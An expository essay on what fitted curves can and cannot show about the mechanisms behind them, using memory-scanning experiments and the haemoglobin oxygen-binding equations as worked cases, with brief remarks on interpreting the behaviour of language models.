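# What simple curve fits of AI behaviour can and cannot show about mechanisms

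## What a fitted curve says and what a claim about mechanism adds

Curve fitting means choosing an equation, and the numbers in it, so that the equation follows a set of measurements. Scientists use it to describe how fast people forget, how a nerve cell responds to electric current and how an AI system's errors shrink as its builders train it on more text. The result is a phenomenological model, which describes how a system's output varies with its conditions but not which parts produce that output. A claim about mechanism identifies the parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Such a claim can be false even where the equation is accurate.

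The difference matters for AI because researchers usually know much more about how a large model behaves than about how it works inside. When two or three numbers describe that behaviour closely, people readily assume the numbers measure something inside the model. Psychologists and biologists were tempted to make the same assumption long before language models (AI systems that learn to continue text) existed, and they developed most of the tools for judging whether it is justified.

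### Three equations

A power law has the form y = a·x^(−b) and makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With a = 100 and b = 0.5, y is 100 at x = 1, 50 at x = 4 and 25 at x = 16, so every fourfold increase in x halves y. An exponential, y = a·e^(−cx), loses a fixed proportion at every equal step. With a = 100 and c = 0.231, y halves every three units, from 100 at x = 0 to 50 at x = 3 and 25 at x = 6. The exponential's proportional rate of loss is always c, while the power law's is b/x, which falls as x grows. If x counts days, the power law above loses about 5% a day around day 10 and only 0.5% a day around day 100.

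The sigmoid is the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It converts log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), into the probability p. Suppose a pupil's log-odds of answering a question correctly start at −2 and each lesson adds 0.5. The probability is then 0.12 before any lessons, 0.50 after four and 0.88 after eight. The probability rises fastest in the middle even though every lesson adds the same amount to the log-odds, so a steep middle doesn't show that anything in the pupil changed suddenly at that point.

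### How closely an equation follows the data

Researchers usually report goodness of fit as the correlation r between the equation's values and the measured ones, or as R², the share of the variation in the data that the equation accounts for. R² is 1 − SSE/SST, where SSE is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the equation, and SST is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and their average. An equation of the wrong form can still give values near 1. The best straight line through the first ten square numbers, from 1 to 100, is y = 11x − 22, with r = 0.975 and R² = 0.95. But at x = 1 the line gives −11, where the true value is 1, and at x = 20 it gives 198, where the true value is 400.

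That line has two free parameters, its slope and its height, which are numbers the researcher chooses to make the equation match the data. Adding free parameters never worsens the best fit. A polynomial with ten free parameters would pass exactly through any ten points, including their measurement errors. The standard protection is to fit the equation to part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest, called the held-out data, because an equation that fits the noise in one sample will predict the next sample badly.

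The location of the held-out points matters a good deal. The power law above passes through 50 at x = 4 and 25 at x = 16, and an exponential can pass through the same two points. Between them the curves are never more than five apart, so points held out at random from that range would hardly separate the two. At x = 64 the power law gives 12.5 and the exponential gives 1.6, so a single held-out point that far outside the range would separate them.

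Some competing curves stay close to each other over the whole range. The cumulative normal curve, Φ(x), gives the share of a bell-shaped distribution that lies below x. It is natural for a model in which a person responds whenever a signal plus bell-shaped noise exceeds a threshold. The sigmoid, or logistic curve, is natural for a model in which evidence adds to the log-odds. *Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter on the mathematics of mental tests, cites a 1952 result that the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere after rescaling by 1.7. Camilli (1994) explains in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory* that a factor of 1.702 minimises the largest gap.

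| x | Cumulative normal Φ(x) | Logistic σ(1.702x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.701 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.968 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.9940 |

An ordinary correlation will not tell these columns apart. At x = 0.5 the gap is about 0.009, and an experimenter would need roughly ten thousand trials at that point for the gap to reach twice the standard error. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, shows that the stretch needed to match the curves exactly is about 1.6 near the centre and 1.8 where they reach 0.96, so no single rescaling makes them agree throughout. The difference should be easier to detect in the tails. At x = 3 the normal curve implies about 3 failures in 2,000 trials and the logistic about 12. An experiment could detect that difference if participants did not also press the wrong key a few times in every thousand trials,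 but in practice they may.

The chapter on mental tests also gives a formula for multiple-choice questions and states that the formula's empirical validity does not depend on the psychological hypothesis that suggested it. The hypothesis is that an examinee knows the answer with probability Φ and otherwise guesses, succeeding with probability c. The chance of a correct answer is then c + (1 − c)Φ. With five options and blind guessing, c is 0.2, so an examinee who knows the answer half the time is right 60% of the time. The formula would hold just as well if examinees never guessed blindly but partial knowledge kept their chance of a correct answer from falling below the same c.

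### When a good fit is persuasive

Psychologists long treated close fits as support for their theories. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), called this a mistake when the theory has free parameters, because the fit alone leaves out three things the reader needs to know. The first is how flexible the theory is, meaning which results it could not have matched. The second is how variable the data are, and so how firmly they rule out results that would contradict the theory. The third is how likely other results were, since the theory might have matched any outcome that anyone would have expected. They added that there seemed to be no theory in the history of psychology that had rested mainly on good fits and led to demonstrable progress. They proposed instead to work out which results would contradict the theory, check how firmly the data rule those results out, and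 ask whether other plausible results would have contradicted it.

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, quantified this complaint using an imagined trial of two treatments, A and B, each with an unknown success rate. Under a vague hypothesis, A's rate is below 0.5 and B's is above it. Under a specific one, A's rate is between 0.2 and 0.3 and B's is between 0.7 and 0.8. In the imagined results, a quarter of the patients on A recover and three quarters of those on B do, so both hypotheses fit perfectly. They then computed Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under a hypothesis than under an alternative, here the assumption that all pairs of rates are equally likely.

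| Patients per treatment | Specific hypothesis | Vague hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.53 | 3.89 |
| 4 | 4.37 | 2.64 |

The specific hypothesis gains more support from four patients per treatment than the vague one gains from twenty. This is because the vague hypothesis covers a quarter of all possible pairs of rates, so its Bayes factor can never exceed 4 however many patients the trial enrols, and at 3.89 it has almost reached that limit. The specific hypothesis covers one hundredth of the pairs, so its limit is 100. It is also riskier, because its Bayes factor drops towards zero as soon as the results stray from the predicted range.

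Vanpaemel (2020) argues in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that a theory is strongly tested only if a bad fit was plausible as well as possible. Readers therefore need more than the fit and a measure of the theory's flexibility, which shows only whether a bad fit was possible. A theory of forgetting might rule out every curve on which memory improves steadily with delay. It would exclude a large share of all imaginable curves, but nobody expected those curves, so the theory was unlikely to fail. Vanpaemel proposes that researchers write down a "data prior", a statement of which outcomes are plausible and how plausible, before they take the results into account. They can then check whether the theory excluded any plausible outcomes.

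The proposal depends on the judgement of whoever writes the data prior, and a rival researcher may write a different one. It is also a coarse test. Van Dongen and colleagues point out that both of their hypotheses pass it, because even the vague one makes 14 or more successes out of 20 on treatment A very improbable, and that result was plausible beforehand. They treat Vanpaemel's condition as a minimum and use Bayes factors to grade the hypotheses that meet it. A researcher who fits a curve should therefore name the other curves that a knowledgeable person might have expected, and show that the favoured theory would have failed on them.

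### What counts as a mechanism

A theory can pass a severe test of its predictions and still be wrong about what produces the behaviour it predicts. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, a paper on simulated societies in which language models play the people. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, because sliding one along the other adds logarithms. The sticks reproduce the human skill, but most people don't multiply that way.

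In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver calls a model that merely reproduces the relation of input to output a phenomenal, or phenomenological, model. The paper also lists other models that are useful without explaining. Some sketch an explanation and cover the gaps with filler terms, and others show how something could come about, without regard to how it does. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver turned the contrast into a requirement. They hold that a model explains only if its variables plausibly map onto parts of the system, or onto the parts' activities, properties or organisation, and the dependencies among the variables plausibly map onto causal relations among the parts.

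It is not entirely clear how much mapping this requires. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, notes that Kaplan elsewhere asks only that at least one variable match an identifiable part of the mechanism and that some dependencies match causal ones. Many fitted curves fail to meet even this weaker requirement. For example, the exponent b of a power law doesn't represent a part of the mechanism until someone finds a part that sets its value.

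The mapping lets us predict what would happen if someone changed the parts. An equation without it may still predict some untested cases. One fitted at delays of one, two and eight days may well predict memory at four days, a delay nobody has tried. Zhao and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in denying that phenomenal models can test counterfactual scenarios at all. But the equation gives no grounds for predicting the effect of a drug that acts on a part of the brain it doesn't represent.

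In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes, such as the product of two numbers, and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, such as digits and carrying, or lengths on a slide rule that stand for logarithms. The implementational level covers the physical material that carries out the steps, such as neurons, wood or silicon. A curve relating input to output bears most directly on the computational level. To identify the algorithm, a researcher needs a further reason to prefer one set of steps over others that would give the same curve.

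Behaviour can sometimes supply that reason. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept that many algorithms can carry out the same task, and that success at the task does not reveal which of them a neural network uses. But they object to a sharp division between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. Odd results in edge cases and patterns of breakdown can indicate a particular algorithm. For example, a slide rule's errors are a small percentage of the answer, whatever its size, while a person multiplying on paper tends to slip on a carried digit and may be off by exactly ten or a hundred. A list of the wrong answers would show this difference, which an average success rate would hide.

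### Explaining without a map of the parts

Ross disputes the mapping requirement, using as a counterexample neurons whose firing rate starts at zero and climbs smoothly as the input current grows. Alan Hodgkin described this pattern in single crab neurons in 1948, and biologists have since found it in cells with very different chemistry, including most neurons of the mammalian cortex. There are more than a hundred molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically uses over a dozen types of channel. An account of one cell's channels therefore cannot explain why such different cells behave alike.

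Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell supplied the core of an answer in 1986. They proved that every model whose transition from rest to firing has a certain geometric form can be transformed into a single equation:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ)·r

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle, θ′ is how fast that position changes, and r is the input. When r is positive, one full cycle takes π/√r, so the firing rate rises from zero in proportion to √r, as in the recordings. Neither θ nor r is a part of the cell. Ross concludes that the equation fails the mapping requirement but is still part of a real explanation, which works because it leaves out the molecular details.

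The argument is good, but it is little help to someone who has only a fit. Ross concedes that the equation on its own could pass for a mere description. The proof that many detailed models reduce to that equation explains the shared behaviour, and a researcher who had only fitted a square-root curve to the firing rates would not have that proof.

Other papers defend abstraction on related grounds. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* argues against Craver that Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse deliberately omits molecular details, and by doing so explains the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of many small events. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) holds that models of the mind should be judged by the ordinary standards of good modelling and can provide good explanations.

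A more modest defence drops the claim to explain what actually happens. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) discusses models that do not structurally resemble their targets, including Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and let each move until, say, a third of its neighbours were of its own kind, and the grid became segregated. This undermined the belief that segregation must come from strong prejudice, though it did not establish how any real city became segregated. Similarly, we can refute the claim that only one particular mechanism could produce a fitted curve by building a second mechanism that also produces it, without having to show that the second is at work in the system.

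### More data or a different experiment

Underdetermination means that the available evidence is consistent with two or more incompatible explanations. Sometimes more evidence of the same kind resolves it. For example, the logistic and the cumulative normal are different curves, so with enough trials, especially in the tails, one of them will eventually fit worse.

In other cases, more of the same data will never help. If a tank leaks through two holes, each losing water in proportion to the level, the level falls as y = a·e^(−(k₁ + k₂)t). Even a perfect record of the level would tell us only the sum of the two rates, k₁ + k₂. If the sum is 0.3, the rates could be 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.25 and 0.05, and the curve would be the same. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Here, only the sum is identifiable from the water level. We could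 find the separate rates by also measuring how much water comes out of one hole.

*Some Latent Trait Models* contains a less obvious example. A researcher gives one test question to several groups of people, each group uniform in ability, and records the share of correct answers in each. Ability has no natural unit, so the researcher can place the groups on the scale at any spacing that keeps their order. Any rising curve, logistic or not, can therefore be made to fit, and testing more people would not change this. Choosing a curve for this question defines the ability scale. The curve for a second question then has a definite shape on that scale, which the researcher can estimate and which may not be logistic.

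So before collecting more data, it helps to ask whether the rival explanations predict any difference that the current kind of measurement could record. They may not, since two neural networks can compute the same function by different steps. If the explanations predict the same output for every input, an experiment can decide between them only by examining or altering the system's internals.

### Two senses of belief

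This confusion is easy to make with the word "belief", which has two uses that require different evidence. In the predictive sense, a belief is a state that an observer attributes to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour well. A player who expects a chess program to move its queen because it "believes" the queen is under attack is using the word this way, and only needs to be right about the move. In the representational sense, a belief is an internal state that stands for how things are and causes behaviour accordingly. For the chess program, some part of its memory would have to register the attack, and the program would have to move differently if an engineer altered that part. Williams and colleagues similarly describe representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. The predictive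 sense is closer to what the philosopher Frances Egan, as Zhao and colleagues describe her view, calls an "intentional gloss", an interpretation that a theorist adds to a computation and must justify separately because the computation alone does not guarantee it. A sigmoid that tracks a language model's answers as its prompt grows longer can support a claim of belief in the predictive sense, as can a consistent pattern of choices. To support a claim of belief in the representational sense, a researcher also has to find such an internal state and show that it causes the answers or choices.

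## Memory scanning: a straight line with two explanations

Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to know how people look something up in a list they have just memorised. He could not observe the search, which takes a fraction of a second, so he measured how response times changed with the length of the list. The times lay almost exactly on a straight line, and he inferred from the line how the search works. Within a few years, other psychologists showed that a very different kind of search would produce the same line.

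### Sternberg's experiment

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, reported two versions of the task. In the first, eight students saw a series of one to six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. About two seconds later a test digit appeared. The students pulled one lever if it had been in the series and another if it had not, and then tried to recall the series in order. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so forgetting can hardly explain the response times.

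The average response time rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit, with a standard error of 3.8. The fitted line was roughly 397 + 38n milliseconds, where n is the number of digits, or 435 for one digit and 625 for six. The line explained 99.4% of the variance in the averages. In the second version, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for a long run of trials. The slope was 38.3, and the line again explained 99.4% of the variance. A line with two free parameters will often come close to three averages, so the second fit is weak evidence by itself, but the agreement between the two slopes is more impressive.

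Sternberg also compared the slopes for "yes" and "no" responses. In the first experiment they differed by 9.6 milliseconds per digit, mainly because "yes" responses to one-digit lists were unusually fast. For lists of two to six digits, the difference was 3.1 milliseconds per digit, with a standard error of 3.2. In the second experiment, the difference was 1.6 milliseconds per digit.

### Why he inferred a serial, exhaustive search

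A serial search compares the test digit with one remembered digit at a time. If each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, each extra digit adds 38 milliseconds, so response time rises in a straight line. The 397 milliseconds then cover everything that does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the arm. On this reading, people scan about 26 digits a second, roughly four times as fast as they can silently name them.

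Sternberg also concluded, more surprisingly, that the search is exhaustive, meaning that it continues to the end of the list even after a match. His evidence was that the "yes" and "no" slopes were nearly equal. A search that stopped at a match would need n comparisons for a "no" response but only (n + 1)/2 on average for a "yes", or five and three for a list of five digits. The "yes" line would then be half as steep as the "no" line, a difference of about 19 milliseconds per digit, which is far more than he found.

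Sternberg pointed out that scanning the whole list can be faster than stopping at a match. Suppose that checking whether a match has occurred takes 100 milliseconds and the scan has to pause for it. Scanning six digits and checking once takes 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 milliseconds. Checking after every comparison takes 138 milliseconds per digit. When the answer is "yes", the scan then stops after 3.5 digits on average, which takes 483 milliseconds.

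Sternberg also considered a parallel search, in which all the comparisons start at once. Longer lists would take no longer to search if every comparison took the same fixed time. They would take longer if the times varied at random, because the response can't come until the slowest comparison finishes, and the slowest of six is usually slower than the slowest of two. But if the comparisons are independent of one another, this increase has a mathematical limit, and the rise in Sternberg's data exceeded it.

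An example shows why independent comparisons do not produce a straight line. Suppose n comparisons start together and each takes an exponentially distributed time with average m, so its chance of finishing in the next moment is the same however long it has been running. The first finishes after m/n on average, the next after a further m/(n − 1), and so on until the last, which takes a further m. The average total is m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), so each extra digit adds less time than the one before. For the total to rise by 190 milliseconds between one digit and six, m must be 131 milliseconds. The second digit then adds 66 milliseconds and the sixth only 22. Sternberg tested a curve of approximately this shape, and the data departed from it significantly in both experiments.

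His case was stronger than the ones Roberts and Pashler criticised for resting only on a good fit, because he also named a plausible rival explanation and showed that it failed. But he ruled out only parallel searches in which each comparison runs at the same speed however many others are running.

### The same line from a parallel search

Suppose instead that the comparisons share a fixed total capacity of v items per second. With n items unfinished, each has a rate of v/n, so the combined rate at which some item finishes is n × v/n = v, and the average wait for the first completion is 1/v. The finished item's capacity then goes to the remaining n − 1 items, which each run at v/(n − 1). Their combined rate is again v, so the next completion takes another 1/v on average. The search ends after n such waits, for an average total of n/v. If v is about 26 items per second, 1/v is about 38 milliseconds,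 which matches the slope of Sternberg's line.

For a list of three items, the average waits are:

| Items still unfinished | Independent comparisons | Shared capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | m/3 | 1/v |
| 2 | m/2 | 1/v |
| 1 | m | 1/v |
| Total | 1.83m | 3/v |

Atkinson, Holmgren and Juola published this model in 1969 in *Processing time as influenced by the number of elements*, describing the capacity as a fixed amount of "processing energy". They asked eight students to look for a given letter in displays of one to five consonants. The time to press the response key rose by 23.8 milliseconds per letter for "yes" and 26.2 for "no". A serial exhaustive search fitted most of these results well, but the parallel model made the same predictions, so the experiment could not distinguish between them. They added that the capacity need not be divided equally. Any division gives the same total time,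 as long as all the capacity stays in use.

The two searches can match in the whole distribution of total times, as well as in the average. This happens if the serial comparisons also take exponentially distributed times averaging 1/v, because both searches then consist of n independent waits with the same distribution. No number of trials of Sternberg's task could then distinguish them, so the order of processing is not identifiable from these data, in the sense used in the previous section.

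The mathematical psychologist James Townsend (1971), in *A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes*, summarised when serial and parallel systems can be told apart and suggested stronger tests. A serial search can also imitate a parallel one. If its first comparison took m/3, its second m/2 and its third m, it would match the independent parallel search in the table. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, recounts how he and Dirk Vorberg later proved equivalences between wide classes of serial and parallel models. He cautions that these equivalences are between mathematical descriptions, so a parallel machine does not work like a serial one just because the same formula describes its finishing times.

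### What survives of the inference

The straight line still counts against independent comparisons that run at full speed whatever the length of the list. According to Townsend, it mainly shows a limit on capacity, which could come from serial processing, a shared resource or some mixture of the two. A flat line would have been more informative about the order of processing, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in exact proportion to the number of items, which is hard to believe.

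The slope of 38 milliseconds is also the same in both models, but it measures different things. In the serial search it is the time one comparison takes, while in the shared-capacity search it is the average interval between completions. With six digits, the shared-capacity comparisons all start together and finish one by one, on average after 38, 76, 114, 152, 190 and 228 milliseconds, so the average comparison lasts 133 milliseconds.

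The argument for exhaustive search holds up better, though not in every case. In the shared-capacity model, the comparison with the matching digit is equally likely to finish at any point in the order, so stopping early would again halve the "yes" slope. But if all the comparisons finished at the same moment, and that moment came 38 milliseconds later for each extra digit, stopping at a match would save no time and the slopes would be equal anyway. Atkinson and colleagues noted that exhaustive and early-stopping search may become indistinguishable when processing times depend completely on one another. Such perfect synchrony is unlikely in a brain, but the equal slopes do not rule it out.

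Many researchers kept the serial interpretation because it seemed simpler, but Townsend doubted that it was. In some search tasks practice makes the line nearly flat, and he thought a parallel search becoming less limited was a simpler explanation than a serial search turning into a parallel one. He also warned that "as if serial" soon becomes "serial" when nobody challenges the convention. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, a teaching page for students who have just tried the task, describes their search as serial and exhaustive without any such qualification.

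### Slowing two comparisons separately

A better test needs a situation in which serial and parallel searches produce different response times. One candidate is to make every item a target, so that the response can follow the first completed comparison. More targets then speed up responses in many parallel searches, because any of several comparisons may finish early. A serial search still needs exactly one comparison, so its response time stays the same. Townsend reports that experiments of this kind mostly favoured parallel processing of visual displays. But the test can't distinguish a serial search from the parallel model derived above, in which the comparisons share a fixed capacity. In that model, the first completion takes 1/v on average however many targets there are, just as in a serial search.

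Factorial experiments keep the number of items fixed and change how long each comparison takes. Sternberg introduced an early version in 1969 to identify separate stages of processing, and Townsend and others worked out what parallel systems would do in such an experiment. With two items there are four conditions, since the experimenter can slow neither comparison, only the first, only the second, or both. Suppose a comparison takes exactly 100 milliseconds normally and 150 when slowed, and both must finish before the person can respond.

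| Comparisons slowed | Serial search (ms) | Parallel search (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 100 |
| First only | 250 | 150 |
| Second only | 250 | 150 |
| Both | 300 | 150 |

In the serial search, slowing either comparison adds 50 milliseconds, and slowing both adds 100. In the parallel search, slowing the second comparison adds no time if the first is already slow. The interaction contrast measures this difference. It is the time with both comparisons slowed, minus the two times with only one slowed, plus the time with neither slowed. It is 0 for the serial search and −50 milliseconds for the parallel one.

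Real response times vary, and an average near zero might simply mean that the experiment was too small to detect an interaction. Townsend and Nozawa therefore extended the method in 1995 to whole distributions. For each condition, let S(t) be the share of trials on which the person has not yet responded by time t. The contrast, computed at every t, is

SIC(t) = S_both(t) − S_first(t) − S_second(t) + S_neither(t)

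In the serial example this is −1 between 200 and 250 milliseconds, +1 between 250 and 300, and zero elsewhere. In the parallel example it is −1 between 100 and 150 and is never positive. Random variation smooths the steps but preserves the pattern. A serial search gives a dip followed by a hump of equal area, and a parallel search gives only a dip. The area under the curve is the contrast in average times. The serial prediction is a definite shape, which is much easier to test than the absence of an interaction. The shapes do not depend on the exponential distribution or any other particular one.

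The method assumes that slowing one comparison doesn't change how long the other takes. It still works if parallel comparisons run more slowly because there are two of them, as long as each keeps the same speed until it finishes. But a shared-capacity search breaks the assumption, because one comparison speeds up when the other finishes. Washing ten minutes' worth of plates and fifteen minutes' worth of pans takes twenty-five minutes, whether you finish the plates first or keep switching. Similarly, the total time in a shared-capacity search is the sum of the two comparisons' work, so when the experimenter increases the work each one needs, the contrast has the serial shape. A dip with no hump is therefore good evidence against serial search, but a dip followed by a hump does not rule out a shared-capacity search. For this reason, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination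 of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, insist that researchers consider capacity, dependence between processes and the stopping rule together with the order of processing.

### What the tests found in memory search

Experimenters can slow visual comparisons by dimming part of a display, but a remembered item has no brightness to adjust, so Townsend's laboratory varied how similar the items sounded. Participants memorised two nonsense syllables and then saw a third. If the third was NAL, for example, they would take longer to reject MAL as a match than FAS. The researchers analysed only trials on which the right answer was "no", because both comparisons then have to finish. They also set the delay before the test syllable to either 0.7 or 2 seconds.

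*Short term processing*, a summary from the Indiana University laboratory, reports that some people searched serially and others were strongly parallel. Five people each took part in dozens of sessions. One showed the serial pattern at both delays, and another showed the parallel pattern at both. The other three showed the serial pattern at the short delay and mostly the parallel pattern at the long delay, the opposite of what earlier researchers had suggested. For the consistently parallel participant, slowing both comparisons added about 40 milliseconds less than the sum of the two separate effects. Averaging the five people's data would have hidden these differences and suggested that everyone searched serially.

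Results from five people and two-item lists may not generalise, but other work also found that people differ. *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) found signs of exhaustive search only in some participants, and only when they had to recall the list, as in Sternberg's first experiment. Others seemed to stop searching when they found a match, or to search in parallel with limited resources.

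According to Emory University, Sternberg's 2016 review of the evidence concluded that serial exhaustive search remains the best explanation. He attributes some of the contrary findings to seemingly minor changes in procedure that alter the pattern of response times. That could reconcile some of the results, since people may search serially under his original conditions and in other ways under different ones. But the straight line alone still would not show that the search is serial, because a shared-capacity search would produce the same line under his original conditions.

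## Haemoglobin and the nerve impulse: equations fitted before the molecules were known

In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists fitted equations to measurements of blood and nerve. Like Sternberg, they could not observe the mechanisms that produced their curves, but later researchers could examine the molecules. Two of the equations contain an exponent that looks like a count of parts, so we can compare each exponent with the parts that researchers eventually found.

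### Hill's equation for oxygen in blood

Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and each of its iron atoms can hold one oxygen molecule. If the iron atoms act independently, the share of them carrying oxygen at pressure p is Y = p/(K + p), where K is the pressure that fills half of them. This curve is a hyperbola, steepest at zero pressure. In 1890 the chemist Hüfner assumed that haemoglobin followed it. A single measurement is then enough to find K, so he took one reading from each of several samples and averaged the results. The physiologist Christian Bohr later measured the curve point by point and found that it was S-shaped.

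In *Blood and Hemoglobin*, a history of this research, Edsall (1972) quotes J. S. Haldane's remark that a man whose blood suddenly followed Hüfner's curve would immediately die of asphyxia. Hüfner's K was about 4 millimetres of mercury, so blood would still be 83% saturated with oxygen at a pressure of 20 millimetres and would release little oxygen where the body needs it.

The S shape implied that binding some oxygen made haemoglobin readier to bind more. But most chemists believed that each molecule had only one iron atom, which left nothing within the molecule to interact. In 1910 the Cambridge physiologist A. V. Hill suggested that the molecules form clumps, and that a clump of n molecules takes up n oxygens at once. The ratio of full to empty clumps is then proportional to pⁿ, which gives

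Y = pⁿ/(K + pⁿ)

log(Y/(1 − Y)) = n log p − log K

The second line gives the log-odds that an iron atom is carrying oxygen. These form a straight line with slope n when plotted against log p. Doubling the pressure multiplies the odds by 2ⁿ, so blood that starts 50% saturated rises to 67% if n is 1, 85% if n is 2.5 and 94% if n is 4.

If all the clumps were the same size, n would have to be a whole number. Hill and his colleague Joseph Barcroft found values close to 2.5, and later measurements on human haemoglobin usually give about 2.7 or 2.8. Hill explained the fraction as an average over clumps of different sizes. In 1910 he wrote that he wanted to see whether an equation of this type could fit the observations, rather than to give n and K a direct physical meaning. But by 1913 he was arguing that the oxygen molecules did bind simultaneously, and that partly filled clumps were unstable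 and negligibly rare.

Hill's equation already had a rival from J. B. S. Haldane, then a nineteen-year-old student, who proposed that empty haemoglobin clumps more readily than full haemoglobin, so the clumps break up as they take on oxygen. With suitable constants, his equation also fitted the data. Barcroft and Hill thought Hill's fitted better, but Edsall explains that faulty measurements probably misled them. When n is above 1, Hill's curve is flat at zero pressure, and Barcroft's points seemed to be flat there too. But the chemical Barcroft used to release the oxygen also caused side reactions that consumed a little of the oxygen, which mattered most when there was little to measure. Much later, careful work showed that the curve already slopes upward at zero pressure.

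### Why the exponent is not the number of sites

Gilbert Adair, also at Cambridge, determined the size of the molecule without using a binding curve. The osmotic pressure of a dilute solution depends on how many dissolved molecules it contains, so for a given weight of protein, heavier molecules produce less pressure. In 1925, Adair reported about a quarter of the pressure Hüfner had found. The molecule was therefore four times as heavy as most chemists believed, and it had four iron atoms. In Uppsala, The Svedberg and Robin Fåhraeus independently measured the same weight with a centrifuge. Their results also indicated that the molecules were all the same size, which was incompatible with Hill's mixture of clumps.

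A molecule with four sites that filled all at once would give n = 4, which doesn't fit the data. Adair's equation allows for partly filled molecules:

Y = (a₁p + 2a₂p² + 3a₃p³ + 4a₄p⁴) / [4(1 + a₁p + a₂p² + a₃p³ + a₄p⁴)]

For every empty molecule there are a₁p molecules holding one oxygen, a₂p² holding two, and so on. The numerator is the number of bound oxygens, and the denominator is the number of sites. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are zero, this becomes Hill's equation with n = 4. Hill's equation therefore leaves out every partly filled molecule. For this reason, *The Hill equation revisited* (Weiss, 1997) says that it doesn't describe a physically possible reaction when there are several sites.

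For a molecule with four sites, the slope of the log-odds at half saturation, n, equals the variance in the number of oxygens per molecule. The variance is 4 if every molecule holds either none or four, since each is then two away from the average of two, and 1 if the sites fill independently. A value of 2.8 lies between these because the sites influence one another but some molecules are partly full. Gesztelyi, Zsuga and colleagues (2012), in *The Hill equation and the origin of quantitative pharmacology*, treat n as a measure of both the number of sites and the strength of their interaction. It underestimates the number of sites unless the interaction is extreme.

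*Cooperative Binding* gives the number of binding sites as an upper limit on the Hill coefficient, n. A value of 2.5 therefore already implied that at least three sites were interacting, regardless of how they did so.

Roughton (1965), in *The Oxygen Equilibrium of Mammalian Hemoglobin*, called Hill's equation a "useful phenomenological expression" that had lost its theoretical basis some forty years earlier. According to *A New Model of Hemoglobin Oxygenation*, the equation describes the curve correctly only from about 20–30% to 70–80% saturation. Haldane's mechanism turned out to be real in another animal, the lamprey. Roughton reports that lamprey haemoglobin clearly clumps differently with and without oxygen.

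### Two explanations of cooperation

Adair's equation fits the whole curve well, partly because it has four free parameters, but it does not explain why the later oxygens bind more tightly. Jacques Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed an explanation in 1965. In their model, known as MWC, the molecule has two shapes, T and R, and its four subunits switch between them together. Oxygen binds weakly to T and tightly to R, but within either shape the sites are independent.

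When there is no oxygen, T molecules outnumber R molecules by a factor L. Each bound oxygen multiplies that ratio by c, the affinity of T divided by the affinity of R. With L = 9,000 and c = 0.014, the ratio is 126 with one oxygen, 1.8 with two and 0.025 with three. Most molecules therefore change shape at around the second or third oxygen, and any sites still empty then bind tightly. If α is the pressure multiplied by the affinity of R, the saturation is

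Y = [α(1 + α)³ + Lcα(1 + cα)³] / [(1 + α)⁴ + L(1 + cα)⁴]

In 1966 Daniel Koshland, George Némethy and David Filmer developed an older idea of Linus Pauling's. In their model, KNF, each subunit changes shape when it binds oxygen, which makes its neighbours bind oxygen more readily. A single molecule can therefore contain subunits of both shapes. In a simple version, each bound oxygen multiplies the affinity of the remaining sites by a fixed factor.

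Both models are special cases of Adair's equation. The table compares them, using the values of L and c above for MWC and a factor of 4.62 for KNF. With these values, both models have the same slope at half saturation as the Hill curve, 2.85.

| Pressure (half-saturation = 1) | Hill | KNF | MWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
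| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87.8% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

Measurements at low pressure would easily rule out the Hill curve. But the KNF and MWC curves are never more than about half a percentage point apart, so an experimenter who measured saturation to within 1% could not tell them apart. The two models differ more in how oxygen is distributed among the molecules. At half saturation, 9% of the molecules in the KNF model and 6% in the MWC model hold exactly two oxygens, but a binding curve shows only the average number per molecule.

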